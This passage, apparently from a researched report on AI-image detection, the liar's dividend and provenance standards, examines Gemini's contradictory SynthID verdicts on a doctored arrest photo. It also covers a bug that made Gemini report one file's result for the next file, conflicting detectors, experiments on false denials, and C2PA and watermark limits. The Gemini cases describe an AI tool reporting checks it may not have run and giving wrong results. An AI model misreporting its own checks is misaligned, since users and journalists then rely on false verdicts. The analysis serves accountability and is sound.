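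Less than an hour later, they asked again. Gemini now replied that, based on SynthID, the picture was not made with Google AI, and that the tool couldn't determine whether other AI products had been used. On January 24, The Intercept changed its article and headline to reflect the inconsistent answers.

#### Why nobody outside Google could tell which answer was wrong

The reply that called the picture authentic was wrong, because other evidence shows that somebody altered it. The other two replies contradict each other, and that evidence doesn't show which is right. If the picture has a Google watermark, Gemini was right to report Google AI and later missed the watermark. If it has none, the original reply was a false alarm. Whoever added the tears could have used another company's AI or an ordinary photo editor. Hany Farid told CBS News that AI was likely used but that the method was unclear.

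Checking for the watermark directly would have settled the question, but users had no easy way to do that without Google's own tool. Google had a separate verification portal, but according to Schenk, even in July 2026 it was open only to journalists and media professionals, who had to join a waiting list.

The Intercept sent Google the files and enough information to look up the queries in its logs. Google repeatedly asked for the exact prompt, which the reporters had not saved. A communications manager eventually said the company had nothing more to offer. Anyone who plans to publish a chatbot's verdict should keep the prompt, the file and the full reply, though in this case Google's logs might have been enough.

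#### What proved the alteration

Farid overlaid the two pictures and concluded that somebody had manipulated the White House's version. An overlay mainly shows where two pictures match and where they differ, so other evidence helped establish which face was real. Image search engines found Noem's version online first. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, was at the arrest and said that she was calm and did not cry. Kushner is not a neutral witness, but a video from Levy Armstrong's husband supports his account. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, reported for the Associated Press that the video runs for more than seven minutes, covers the handcuffing and the walk to a government vehicle, and that she does not appear to cry at any point.

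The White House didn't dispute that the picture had been altered. When asked about it, the press office pointed to a post by spokesman Kaelan Dorr that said "the memes will continue".

At least one trained detector judged both pictures correctly, which was useful but not needed to settle the case. The New York Times ran them through Resemble.AI, which judged Noem's real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

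The case depended on having something to compare the picture with. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes the picture as highly realistic, with the change apparent only beside the original. If Noem hadn't posted the original and nobody had filmed the arrest, the main evidence against the picture would have been the word of Levy Armstrong and her lawyer.

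Kushner said the picture could prejudice potential jurors. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, told The Intercept he did not expect it to lead to a dismissal or meaningful sanction. In November 2026, defence lawyers were asking the court to dismiss the protest charges, arguing that they were politically motivated, and prosecutors disagreed (Combs, 2026, *Cities Church Protest*).

### The same answer for different files

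In July 2026, Schenk and colleagues at the fact-checking site Lead Stories found another fault in Gemini's SynthID check, and this time they could reproduce it. While checking a video, they got a positive result for a SynthID watermark in one chat and negative results in later chats.

To find out why, Schenk prepared four files. Two came from Gemini: a picture of a confused-looking robot and a short video animated from it. The other two were a phone photograph of a confused-looking fact-checker and a brief clip of the same person. Schenk opened a separate chat for each file, uploaded it, and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark. He then uploaded the matching file of the other kind to the same chat and asked again.

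In all four chats, Gemini repeated its conclusion about the first file when asked about the next one. It reported no watermark in an AI-made file that followed a genuine one, and a watermark in a genuine file that followed an AI-made one. Other staff reproduced the fault with different files, and it also occurred when a video followed a picture.

Schenk suspected that Gemini mixed up the results somewhere between calling the detector and reporting back. The test strongly supports this, because each file came first in one chat and second in another, and the answer depended on the order. Order should not affect a watermark reader that examines one file at a time. Each time, a graphic also appeared to show Gemini contacting a detection tool. Schenk advised users to open a new chat for every file. On July 16, Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests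 appeared to confirm it.

This fault doesn't obviously explain The Intercept's results. In January Gemini's answers about a single file varied, and in July it gave the same answer for different files. The Intercept also doesn't say whether it opened a new chat each time.

#### A wrong reading and a wrong report

To give a user a correct answer, a chatbot with a watermark reader has to call the reader, send it the right file, receive the right result and describe that result accurately. Only an error inside the reader is strictly a detector failure. Gemini may not have run the reader at all before giving The Intercept its "authentic" reply, since the reply didn't mention SynthID.

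Because of this, a watermark reader's error rate, however carefully measured, cannot be taken as the error rate of a chatbot that uses it. A laboratory test of SynthID would have missed the fault Schenk found. Starting a new chat was enough to avoid that fault, but it will probably give the same wrong answer if the reader itself has missed a file's watermark. OpenAI offers its own reader on a standalone website, which removes the chatbot from the process.

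Users can also choose a detector that cannot read the watermark they want to check. Other companies had begun using SynthID, but Gemini could then recognise only content from Google's tools, so it could not be used to check the watermark in a ChatGPT picture.

### When specialist tools conflict

Dedicated detectors can also give investigators contradictory answers. anlen describes two such cases that reached the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. In Mexico, a viral picture supposedly showed President Andrés Manuel López Obrador posing with the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. Public detectors gave conflicting and inconclusive results on two versions of the picture, one of them the suspected original. More advanced AI tools then resolved the question with high confidence, but few journalists and civil society groups have access to them.

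In the other case, pro-Russian accounts had shared a picture of a Ukrainian soldier who had lost several limbs, using it to link the Ukrainian army to Nazism and to make memes. The analysts tried a range of AI detectors and got conflicting results, so they had to trace related accounts, look for pictures in a similar style and use image analysis tools that don't try to detect AI. Accepting a fabricated picture would have helped the propaganda, and rejecting a genuine one would have meant denying that a badly wounded man existed.

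When tools disagree about a picture and its suspected original is available, a stronger tool can compare the two versions. If there is only one picture, it makes more sense to investigate who posted it and what else they have posted than to keep adding detectors, which may share the same weaknesses.

### Which kind of failure does most harm?

A false all-clear is dangerous mainly because it gives people who already have doubts a reason to stop checking, as it did for those who asked AI Mode about the Co picture. It is unknown how many people the answer persuaded, and the picture would have spread without it. The harm would be greater for someone with less evidence than Levy Armstrong had. If no camera recorded an arrest, officials could publish a fake picture of the person crying, and a chatbot could say it was authentic.

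When a tool reverses its answer, the danger is smaller for people who see all the answers, because the contradiction is a warning. But most people see only one. The Intercept got conflicting replies only because Google asked it to try again after the story was published. Others could have quoted whichever reply suited them, as X users did with Grok's contradictory replies about Netanyahu's fingers. The reversal also forced a correction to the story, even though its central claim, that the White House had posted a doctored picture, was right and never depended on SynthID.

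Asking a chatbot the same question several times is an easy precaution, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that it is right. In Schenk's four chats, Gemini never changed an answer, and half of its answers were wrong.

Openly saying "cannot tell" distorts people's beliefs least, because it should leave their estimate of the odds of fakery roughly unchanged. When the response force's analysts reported low confidence in the walkie-talkie recording from Sudan, anlen judged that giving no answer was better than giving a bad one. That seems right, but without a verdict the recording was harder to use as evidence against the military leaders whose orders it supposedly captured. anlen also wants tools to explain why they failed, because users may not otherwise notice the failure.

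Readers can mistake even a careful answer for confirmation that something is real. Gemini's final reply to The Intercept ruled out only Google's AI, leaving open the possibility that another tool was used. Someone scrolling past a screenshot of the reply could easily remember "not made with Google AI" as "real".

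## Who gains when authenticity is in doubt?

A politician caught on a genuine recording can apologise, keep quiet, or claim the recording is fake. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted that the last option would become more attractive as convincing fakes spread. They called this benefit the liar's dividend.

Chesney and Citron described two ways a liar can benefit from doubt about recordings, a benefit they called the liar's dividend. The liar can produce an altered video that seems to contradict the accusation, which is risky if anyone involved has the skill to expose it. More simply, the liar can claim that the genuine recording is a deepfake. People who have heard about deepfakes are more likely to believe this, so Chesney and Citron reasoned that the dividend grows as the public learns about them. They also expected bias to help the liar,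 because people who dislike what a video shows can use the possibility of a deepfake as an excuse to ignore it.

Software posed little threat to liars when Chesney and Citron were writing. They quoted Hany Farid's view that forensic technology able to conclusively tell real from fake was decades away.

Doubt about a recording can benefit people who do not appear in it. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes a video that showed the president of Gabon in good health. An allegation that it was a deepfake helped to set off an unsuccessful military coup. Whether or not the video was genuine, those who stood to gain from the doubt were not in it. In 2026, Netanyahu's enemies likewise used doubts about genuine videos to spread rumours of his death.

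### Five experiments on false denials

Schiff and colleagues were the first to test the liar's dividend experimentally. They proposed two ways a false denial could win a politician support. In the first, which they call informational uncertainty, the politician suggests that nobody can be sure what is true any more, and people who are unsure hesitate to blame anyone. In the second, oppositional rallying, the politician accuses enemies of inventing the story, which gives supporters a reason to stay loyal.

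Politicians have used both routes. After police violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012" and advised patience. Tapes captured Jim Fouts, an American mayor, making derogatory comments about women and Black people. He said his opponents had released "phony" tapes to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed that the tapes were real.

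The experiments surveyed 15,287 American adults online between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some read a transcript and others watched the clip, which lasted about ten seconds. Some then saw no response from the politician, while others read a denial written by the researchers. In *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, Williamson quotes the lines "you can't know what's true these days" and "my opponents would say anything to hurt me" from the two versions of the denial.

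Finally, participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The researchers combined the four answers and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary. Political psychologists call an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium.

| Study | Participants | Scandal presented as | Compared with | Main result for false claims of misinformation |
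|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2021) | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence | Text: uncertainty +0.19, rallying +0.15. Video: no significant gain |
| 2 (spring 2021) | 2,518 | Text | Silence | Uncertainty +0.08, borderline |
| 3 (October 2021) | 2,996 | Text | Apology | Uncertainty +0.10 |
| 4 (November 2022) | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence | Text: uncertainty +0.24, rallying +0.21. Video: rallying +0.14, no significant gain from uncertainty |
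| 5 (November 2022) | 2,838 | Text | Silence | Belief in the scandal fell from 44% to about 35% |

When the scandal was reported as text, the uncertainty denial raised support by 0.17 standard deviations over silence and the rallying denial by 0.21, averaged over the four studies that made this comparison. In the first study, about 44% of readers said they would not support a politician who kept quiet, compared with 32% to 34% after a false denial. Most readers whose views shifted did not become enthusiastic supporters. Members of the other party moved, on average, from strongly rejecting the politician to rejecting them less strongly.

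The rallying denial gained 0.28 on the politician's own side, where the theory predicts it should mainly work, but it also gained 0.17 among members of the other party. The uncertainty denial worked across party lines too, so the two routes are probably less distinct than the theory suggests.

It is also unclear whether the denials worked by making people doubt the scandal. Belief in the story did not fall significantly in the first, second and fourth studies. It did fall in the fifth, which used a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the remark. Some participants may have warmed to the politician without doubting the story, perhaps because a combative denial made the politician look strong or because they shared the politician's distrust of journalists.

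#### Against an apology and against a plain "no"

In the third study, politicians who falsely claimed misinformation did 0.10 standard deviations better than those who apologised. Politicians who denied the story without mentioning misinformation did not do significantly better than those who apologised.

However, the study did not find a significant difference between the two kinds of denial. Claiming misinformation did better by 0.06, which could easily be chance. This weakens the idea that fakes have given liars something new. Politicians have always denied things, and the gain in these experiments may come mostly from denial itself. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that plain denials may work better now that people expect misinformation. Testing that would require comparable data from before the age of "fake news".

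A single false claim also did not damage trust in the media, compared with silence. Trust was already low, with 23% to 33% of participants who saw no denial trusting the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that journalists got the story right.

#### Video, and the effect of a fact-check

False claims that a scandal was fake mostly failed when participants had watched it on video. Three of the four video tests found no significant gain, the opposite of what a theory about deepfakes would predict. The researchers think people see video as harder to fake than text. The wording may also explain part of the gap between video and text, since participants in the video groups read that somebody had made a deepfake, which requires them to believe more than a simple statement that a story is false.

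The fourth test, of the rallying denial in November 2022, did find a gain, but its cause is uncertain. The study ran just after the US midterm elections, when party feeling was high, and recruited participants through a different company. Participants were also more aware of deepfakes, as only 8% had never heard of them, compared with 22% in the first study. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff and colleagues suggested in 2024 that growing awareness might make such claims more effective.

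In the second study, one group read the uncertainty denial and then a fact-check rejecting it. The politician's gain disappeared, and Williamson concludes that fact-checking effectively eliminates the dividend. That is a generous reading, because the gain without the fact-check was only 0.08 and nobody tested a fact-check on the larger gains in the other studies.

Less encouragingly, the politician in this experiment who lied and was fact-checked did about as well as one who had said nothing.

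The design has other limits. Participants read the denial only once, immediately after the scandal, while real scandals last for weeks and involve many voices. The remarks were fairly minor, and the politicians were out of office. The design did not test audio alone or show participants a detector's verdict. Data collection ended in November 2022, before convincing video generators were widely available, so denials may no longer fail against video.

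### Lying about video after 2022

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) thought it premature to conclude that video resists false denials. They noted that participants had found half of Schiff and colleagues' videos somewhat familiar, and that people tend to believe things they have come across before.

The researchers recruited people for their own experiment in early 2024 through German-language social media and a survey-sharing site. Participants watched genuine footage of one of two US state legislators slurring their speech, and were told to imagine finding it online with a claim that the legislator was drunk. They then read a statement, supposedly from the legislator, that either apologised or called the video a deepfake. After the researchers removed careless answers, 182 people remained, most of them students.

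Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. The two politicians averaged 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The gain over apologising was far larger than Schiff and colleagues found for text.

Participants also rated whether the video was technically manipulated, on a scale where 1 meant no, 4 undecided and 7 yes. The deepfake claim raised the average from 4.09 to 5.21 for one video and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other. Oddly, in the first comparison, people who had just read an apology for what the video showed were still, on average, undecided about whether it was manipulated.

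Grohmann and colleagues call their findings clear evidence of a dividend for video, but in their own analysis only about 0.20 of the 1.22 points that the deepfake claim added to the leadership rating came through the belief that the video was manipulated. Much of the rest probably reflects the harm done by apologising, since a politician who admits to being drunk at work has confirmed a reason to think them a poor leader. The experiment had no group in which the politician kept quiet, so it shows that lying about a video can beat confessing, but not whether lying beats silence. Schiff and colleagues mostly found no gain for video when they compared lying with silence.

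The German participants also had no stake in Texas or Connecticut politics, so party loyalty can't explain the result. But the result may not carry over to voters judging their own candidates.

If people do ignore most denials of video, innocent politicians suffer as well as guilty ones. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, ran an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing, but text fakes did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. A reliable detector would therefore be most valuable to someone who truthfully says a video is fake, because their word alone may not be enough.

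### Suspicion that needs no liar

The size of the liar's dividend depends partly on how suspicious people already are. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow reported in 2022 that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos, without making them better at telling fakes from genuine ones. Such a warning works much like lowering a detector's threshold, in that people catch more fakes but only by calling more genuine videos fake.

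The finding supports Chesney and Citron's prediction that educating the public about deepfakes would increase the liar's dividend. There is still reason to mention deepfakes, because people who have never heard of them are easy to fool. But it is hard to find a warning that improves people's judgment as well as raising doubt.

Newer work suggests that people often doubt genuine media even when nobody has disputed it. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 people judged political images drawn from a pool of 40 that had circulated on social media, some AI-made and some authentic. As the title indicates, participants doubted authentic photographs. Listeners also seem to be growing more suspicious, since those in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* correctly identified fewer genuine recordings than listeners did in 2021.

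One false denial probably adds little to general distrust of the media. Grohmann and colleagues, like Schiff and colleagues, found that a politician's false denial did not significantly change trust in the media. Grohmann and colleagues also found that participants who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media slightly less. Thinking the video was manipulated may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrust the media may be quicker to call a video fake.

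### Denials in Sudan, Ghana and France

Outside experiments, a denial can fail badly. In 2023, during Sudan's civil war, a recording leaked in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others expressed controversial views on the country's 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol posted a statement calling it AI-generated, arguing that samples of the men's voices were publicly available and that it was now easy to imitate anyone, even the dead. The recording was authentic, according to Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*.

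Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of him and 1.9% expressed belief in him. The most common theme among the distrustful comments was that AI couldn't have made the recording. One commenter pointed to overlapping voices and a GPS device audible in the background, and others mentioned inside jokes and local slang. Other commenters cared less about the technology. One told Ardol, in effect, to stand by his words, and another said people had long known his true nature.

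The sample has weaknesses. People who liked or commented on posts on X were not typical Sudanese, Mohamed left out comments with profanity, and anyone whom Ardol persuaded may have kept quiet. Still, the denial won over only two commenters in a hundred, so the liar's dividend was small.

Ardol's case would be stronger now because voice generators have improved a great deal since 2023. The commenters' best technical argument was that AI at that time could not produce a messy conversation between several people.

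Mohamed also examined a fake, an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, supposedly discussing an attack on civilians. An Israeli news presenter shared it in March 2024. Of 106 popular comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust. Only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI. Many commenters attacked the presenter's motives, and some accepted the recording as genuine but defended what it seemed to show the army doing. Distrust of the person posting led commenters to the right answer about both recordings, but judging by the source would have misled them if a trusted politician had denied a genuine recording.

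In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. Forensic experts contradicted him but had trouble documenting their conclusion, while he needed only one sentence to make his claim. Detection tools gave uncertain results on a Ghanaian political figure, possibly in the same case. Those results would not have helped, because an uncertain result does not refute a denial. How many voters believed the candidate is unknown.

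#### A remark that nobody can check

In October 2026, protests in France over living costs led to rioting and looting in Paris and other cities. President Trump blamed Muslim migrants, without evidence. On October 21, French President Emmanuel Macron said there had been foreign manipulation of information about the riots and that people had seen AI-generated images of "scenes that never actually happened in France". *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, notes that he did not identify the images or explain how he knew they were false.

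Macron may well have been right about some images. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), cites a fact-check by the German broadcaster ZDF and Le Monde's reporting on allegedly AI-generated protest pictures, including one of a demonstrator in a Pink Panther costume. It also cites extensive documentation of real violence, including footage of people throwing stones at police vehicles that drew millions of views.

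Macron named no picture, so his remark can't count as a true or a false denial of any particular one, and it would be unfair to cite it as an example of the liar's dividend. He also did not deny that the riots had happened. A remark this vague can still make people doubt genuine footage. A viewer who dislikes a video from Marseille can assume it is one the president meant, and a journalist who wants to check his claim has no file to examine.

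### What a detector adds to a denial

The main reason to fear that detectors will help liars is that a detector's verdict looks like a neutral measurement, while a denial comes from somebody with an obvious reason to lie. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, false denials worked on people who had only read about a scandal but mostly failed on people who had watched video of it. A detector score of "97% fake" beside the video might persuade the second group to doubt what they saw.

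False detector verdicts do circulate as proof. People used AI or Not's result to dismiss the photograph of the burnt body in 2023, and Iran's Tasnim news agency published a detector result against Netanyahu's café video. The people using these verdicts were strangers, political opponents or state media, not someone caught on a genuine recording and trying to escape blame. Ardol, who was in that position, cited advances in AI in general but no test of the recording. There is good evidence that detectors help partisans, but much less that they help the politicians Chesney and Citron had in mind.

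None of the experiments on false denials tested whether a detector's verdict makes a denial more persuasive. The nearest evidence comes from research on lie detection. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants read twelve short statements about past experiences, saw an AI lie detector's prediction for each, and guessed whether each was true. They wrongly rejected the AI's judgments when it confidently accused someone of lying. If viewers treat video detectors the same way, a score of 97% may persuade fewer people than a liar would hope. But those participants were judging strangers, and a politician's supporters want much more to believe that a video is fake.

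#### A detector run once, and a detector run until it agrees

Detectors can also help to refute liars. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, express this as a calculation. They define the dividend as the probability, after any check, that a genuine recording is fake, as judged by a viewer who reasons correctly. If no recordings carry signed records of origin, the chance that a recording is genuine after a detector passes it is

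(1 − π)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of fakes among political recordings, s is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags.

Suppose 30% of recordings are fake. Before any test, a viewer should give each recording a 70% chance of being genuine, so even a genuine one faces 30% doubt, which is the dividend. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings and catches 70% of fakes, a pass raises the chance to 88%. If it catches 90% of fakes instead, a pass raises the chance to 96%, and the dividend shrinks to 4%.

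Darapaneni and colleagues calculate only what happens when a recording passes, but a liar hopes that the detector will flag it. What happens after a flag follows from the same assumptions. In the table, the second and third rows use their assumed detectors, and the last row uses ScamAI's rates from the NewsGuard audit. The last column averages the results for passes and false flags, weighted by how often genuine recordings receive each.

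| Detector | Chance that it is genuine, after a pass | After a flag | Average for genuine recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Catches 90% of fakes, wrongly flags 5% | 96% | 11% | 91% |
| Catches 70% of fakes, wrongly flags 5% | 88% | 14% | 84% |
| Catches 80% of fakes, wrongly flags 40% | 88% | 54% | 74% |

On average, all three detectors make genuine recordings more believable, which hurts liars who deny them. This benefit almost disappears at ScamAI's rates, which come from only 15 pictures of each kind. Even the best of the three falsely flags one genuine recording in 20. A reasonable viewer would then think that recording 89% likely to be fake, which would give the person denying it a far better defence than a bare denial.

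The averages also assume that somebody runs one detector once and reports whatever it returns. A liar who can run several detectors can usually get a favourable result and post only that one. The arming effect and the refuting effect can therefore both be real, depending on who runs the tool and whether they publish every result. Darapaneni and colleagues also point out that most voters do not update their beliefs as the formula requires, and they suspect that the main harm of fakes is to give people permission to disbelieve what is genuine.

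#### Do detectors deter liars?

A detector could deter politicians from making false denials if they expected it to expose them and expected exposure to hurt them. There is little evidence for this. In Schiff and colleagues' fact-checking test, politicians whose false denials were exposed ended up with about as much support as if they had stayed silent, so they risked little by lying. Exposure may do more damage outside an experiment, since journalists can repeat it for weeks and opponents can use it in a campaign.

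False claims of fakery also remain common, making up about a third of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's cases. That figure doesn't rule out deterrence, because nobody can count the lies that politicians decided not to tell.

Investigators have seldom relied on a detector alone to refute false claims of fakery. The café's own photographs supported Netanyahu's video, and a matching page of The Washington Post dated the picture of Mitch McConnell. If a detector also labels many fakes as real, its "real" verdict adds little to such evidence. The Ghanaian case is the best example of forensic analysis contradicting a denial, and that analysis required specialists.

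Better detectors might also change how liars lie. If a politician calls a particular video a deepfake, anyone can test the file. A politician who only says that many fakes are going around can still benefit from the doubt without making a claim that a detector could check.

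## Do provenance records avoid the detectors' errors?

A detector infers a file's likely origin from unintended traces, whereas provenance records and watermarks rely on information that somebody attached deliberately, usually through the camera or AI tool that made the file. This avoids most of the guessing, since a cryptographic signature is either valid or invalid. But most files carry no such information, some of the information that is attached is false, and even accurate information can mislead people about a genuine photograph.

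### How C2PA works, from camera to viewer

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes a standard that is also called C2PA. When a camera that supports the standard saves a picture, its software writes a list of statements about the picture, called assertions. The coalition's own explanation (C2PA, 2025) lists 20 standard kinds of assertion, two of which are compulsory. One describes what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the record to the picture.

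A provenance record is tied to its file by a hash, a short string of characters that a fixed formula computes from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

The software then joins the statements into a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera or on a company's server. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with access to the private key can produce it. The statements, the claim and the signature together form a manifest, which the software normally stores inside the file.

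A signature alone would show only that somebody has a key, so the signer also needs a certificate from an authority on C2PA's published trust list. Under a programme that opened in 2025, C2PA also checks whether products follow its rules, and the certificate records how secure the signing product is. An independent time-stamping service can add proof that the file and its record existed at a given moment.

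If the photographer crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program signs a new manifest that lists the crop and points back to the original. A viewer's software checks three things in the newest manifest:

- The public key in the certificate fits the signature.
- The certificate comes from an authority on the trust list, and nobody had revoked it when the signer used it.
- The hash of the file that the viewer received equals the hash in the manifest.

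Unlike a detector, which applies a threshold, the hash check fails if the picture's data have changed at all, whether a forger altered them or a messaging app compressed them.

### What a valid record proves

A manifest that passes all three checks proves that someone with access to a particular key signed particular statements about this exact file, and that nobody has altered the file or the statements since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true, and C2PA stresses that Content Credentials "do not provide value judgments" about whether they are.

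A camera would produce a valid record for a staged scene. Footage of the 2015 Tianjin explosion could have carried a valid record while X users passed it off as footage of the war in Iran. But the record might have included the date, which would have let anyone who opened it catch the false caption.

A time stamp shows that a file existed by a certain moment, but people can sign old files. So a time stamp from July 12, 2026 on Mitch McConnell's photograph would not have refuted the users who said it dated from 2023. A capture date signed by the camera would have been better evidence, if viewers trusted the camera.

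The signer can also be wrong. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, describes a media company that announced a video verification process using Content Credentials. The company later issued a correction because a social media user had misleadingly edited parts of an older, unrelated video into the one it had "verified". The cryptography may have worked perfectly, since a signature protects a newsroom's conclusion whether or not it is correct.

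The same review reports that researchers had used C2PA to sign forged content, including images of driving licences. One of the standard's drafters replied that most such tests had exposed faulty products, possibly built on older versions, and that critics should judge the standard separately. That may be fair, but someone looking at a disputed picture still depends on the product that signed it.

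### How SynthID marks and reads a picture

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot that would remove a manifest. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version. After an AI model has finished a picture, an encoder program makes slight, invisible changes throughout it, and a matching decoder later looks for them. Because the encoder is applied to finished pictures, it can work with any company's generator.

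SynthID's developers had to balance competing aims. A stronger mark survives more compression and cropping but is more likely to spoil the picture, and a mark that carries more information is harder to read. SynthID can carry some information beyond a yes or no, which lets it serve different models and users. Google relied mainly on human judges to make sure the marks stayed invisible.

A watermark reader's decoder has a threshold, so it makes the same two kinds of error as a detector, but far fewer of them. In Google's own test of SynthID-O, the version it offers to partners, the reader found 99.72% of the marked images after the harshest alterations tested, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method found 83.37% (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). SynthID-O's rates give a positive result a likelihood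 ratio of nearly 1,000, compared with 2 for ScamAI in the NewsGuard audit.

Nobody outside Google has published error rates for the public tool, and Full Fact's five disputed results are a reason not to assume it matches the laboratory figures. Google says people make a million verification requests a day, so even a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce up to 1,000 false alarms daily if most of those files have no watermark.

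These tests also cover ordinary alterations better than deliberate attacks. People can sometimes remove or forge a mark. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible, so they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

#### The public detector and what it covers

On October 7, 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone who signs in, as Simons reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (2026). Users can upload an image, video or audio file, and the site returns either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". For video and audio, it also marks the segments where it found the watermark.

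The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, Apple will follow soon. Recognising OpenAI's marks fixes one problem with Gemini's check, which in July could not recognise the watermark in a ChatGPT picture. But a company can belong to the scheme without its marks being readable on the site. In July, Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, also named ElevenLabs, which makes voice generators, as a partner, but it was not among the four companies whose marks the site recognised in October.

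#### Why a missing watermark proves so little

An AI-made file may lack a readable mark even if it comes from a company that now marks its output. According to Google's guidance for the site, as Rijo summarises it, the file may predate the company's use of SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. OpenAI adds that an audio clip may be too short.

If a share *m* of comparable fakes carry a readable mark, and genuine photographs almost never do, the likelihood ratio (fake to genuine) for finding no mark is about 1 − *m*. For example, if 40% of fakes carry a readable mark, the ratio is 0.6, and finding no mark lowers a 50% suspicion that an image is fake to 37.5%.

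That change is already modest, and it overstates the effect for deliberate deception, because a forger can choose a generator that adds no mark. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), notes that malicious material from open-source models will not carry these signals. For such forgeries *m* is close to zero, so a clean result should barely change the estimated probability that an item is fake.

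### Correct marks on genuine photographs

Even when a provenance record or watermark correctly shows that somebody used AI on a photograph, people may wrongly conclude that the photograph is fake.

In May 2024 Meta began labelling Facebook and Instagram posts "Made with AI", relying partly on AI markers in the files' metadata. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", and in September it moved the label into a menu if a picture had been edited rather than generated with AI. The markers on the retouched photographs could be accurate, since an AI tool had been involved, but the original label suggested that AI had generated the whole picture.

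The standard now supports finer distinctions. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), guidance released in July, centres on a field called the digital source type. The field has separate values for media that an AI model made entirely, existing media that AI augmented or corrected, composites with at least one AI-made element, and human edits. The record's first action should be "created" for something new and "opened" for a file that already existed. A record can also mark the exact region that AI changed, so a viewer could see whether it was the sky or somebody's face.

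Software that reads these records carelessly could still repeat Meta's mistake. In the guidance's example of a file enhanced by AI, the enhancement step has the same source-type value as a picture generated entirely by AI. The enhanced file's record differs in that its first action is "opened" and it links to the original. A platform that searched only for the source-type value would label a news photograph brightened with AI as AI-made. The guidance is also advisory, so companies may record less than it suggests.

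SynthID gives a viewer less information than a full provenance record. For a still image, the site shows only whether a mark is present, so an invented scene and a genuine photograph touched up with Google's AI can get the same result. Reading the mark more accurately wouldn't help, because the site reads it correctly in both cases.

Somebody who wants to discredit a photograph could cause this confusion on purpose. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack, which makes authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. In one of their examples, a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph leaves a mark that is accurate but misleading. They recommend that checking tools display a small copy of the original and outline the edited area, so that people can judge whether the edit matters. This is a good answer, but it needs an intact C2PA record, because a watermark doesn't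 contain the original picture.

### Lost records and unreliable signers

Provenance records often don't survive publication. C2PA acknowledges that platforms that don't support the standard routinely remove or corrupt them. When a social network shrinks a picture, it also changes the picture's data, so the hash would no longer match even if the manifest stayed in the file.

The coalition's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online store, where it can be found if the file loses its own. An invisible watermark can carry a reference number for the copy. Without one, software can compute a fingerprint, a looser kind of hash that stays nearly the same after small changes, and search for a similar one. Because fingerprints give near matches, C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

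#### Sixty combinations of results

Microsoft helped to found C2PA. Young and colleagues examined what happens when a company uses manifests, watermarks and fingerprints together. They assumed that the company generates and signs the media on secure servers and stores every manifest, watermark number and fingerprint. They listed 60 possible combinations of what a checker could find after various attacks and errors. For example, the manifest might be present, absent or mismatched, and the watermark might be readable or not.

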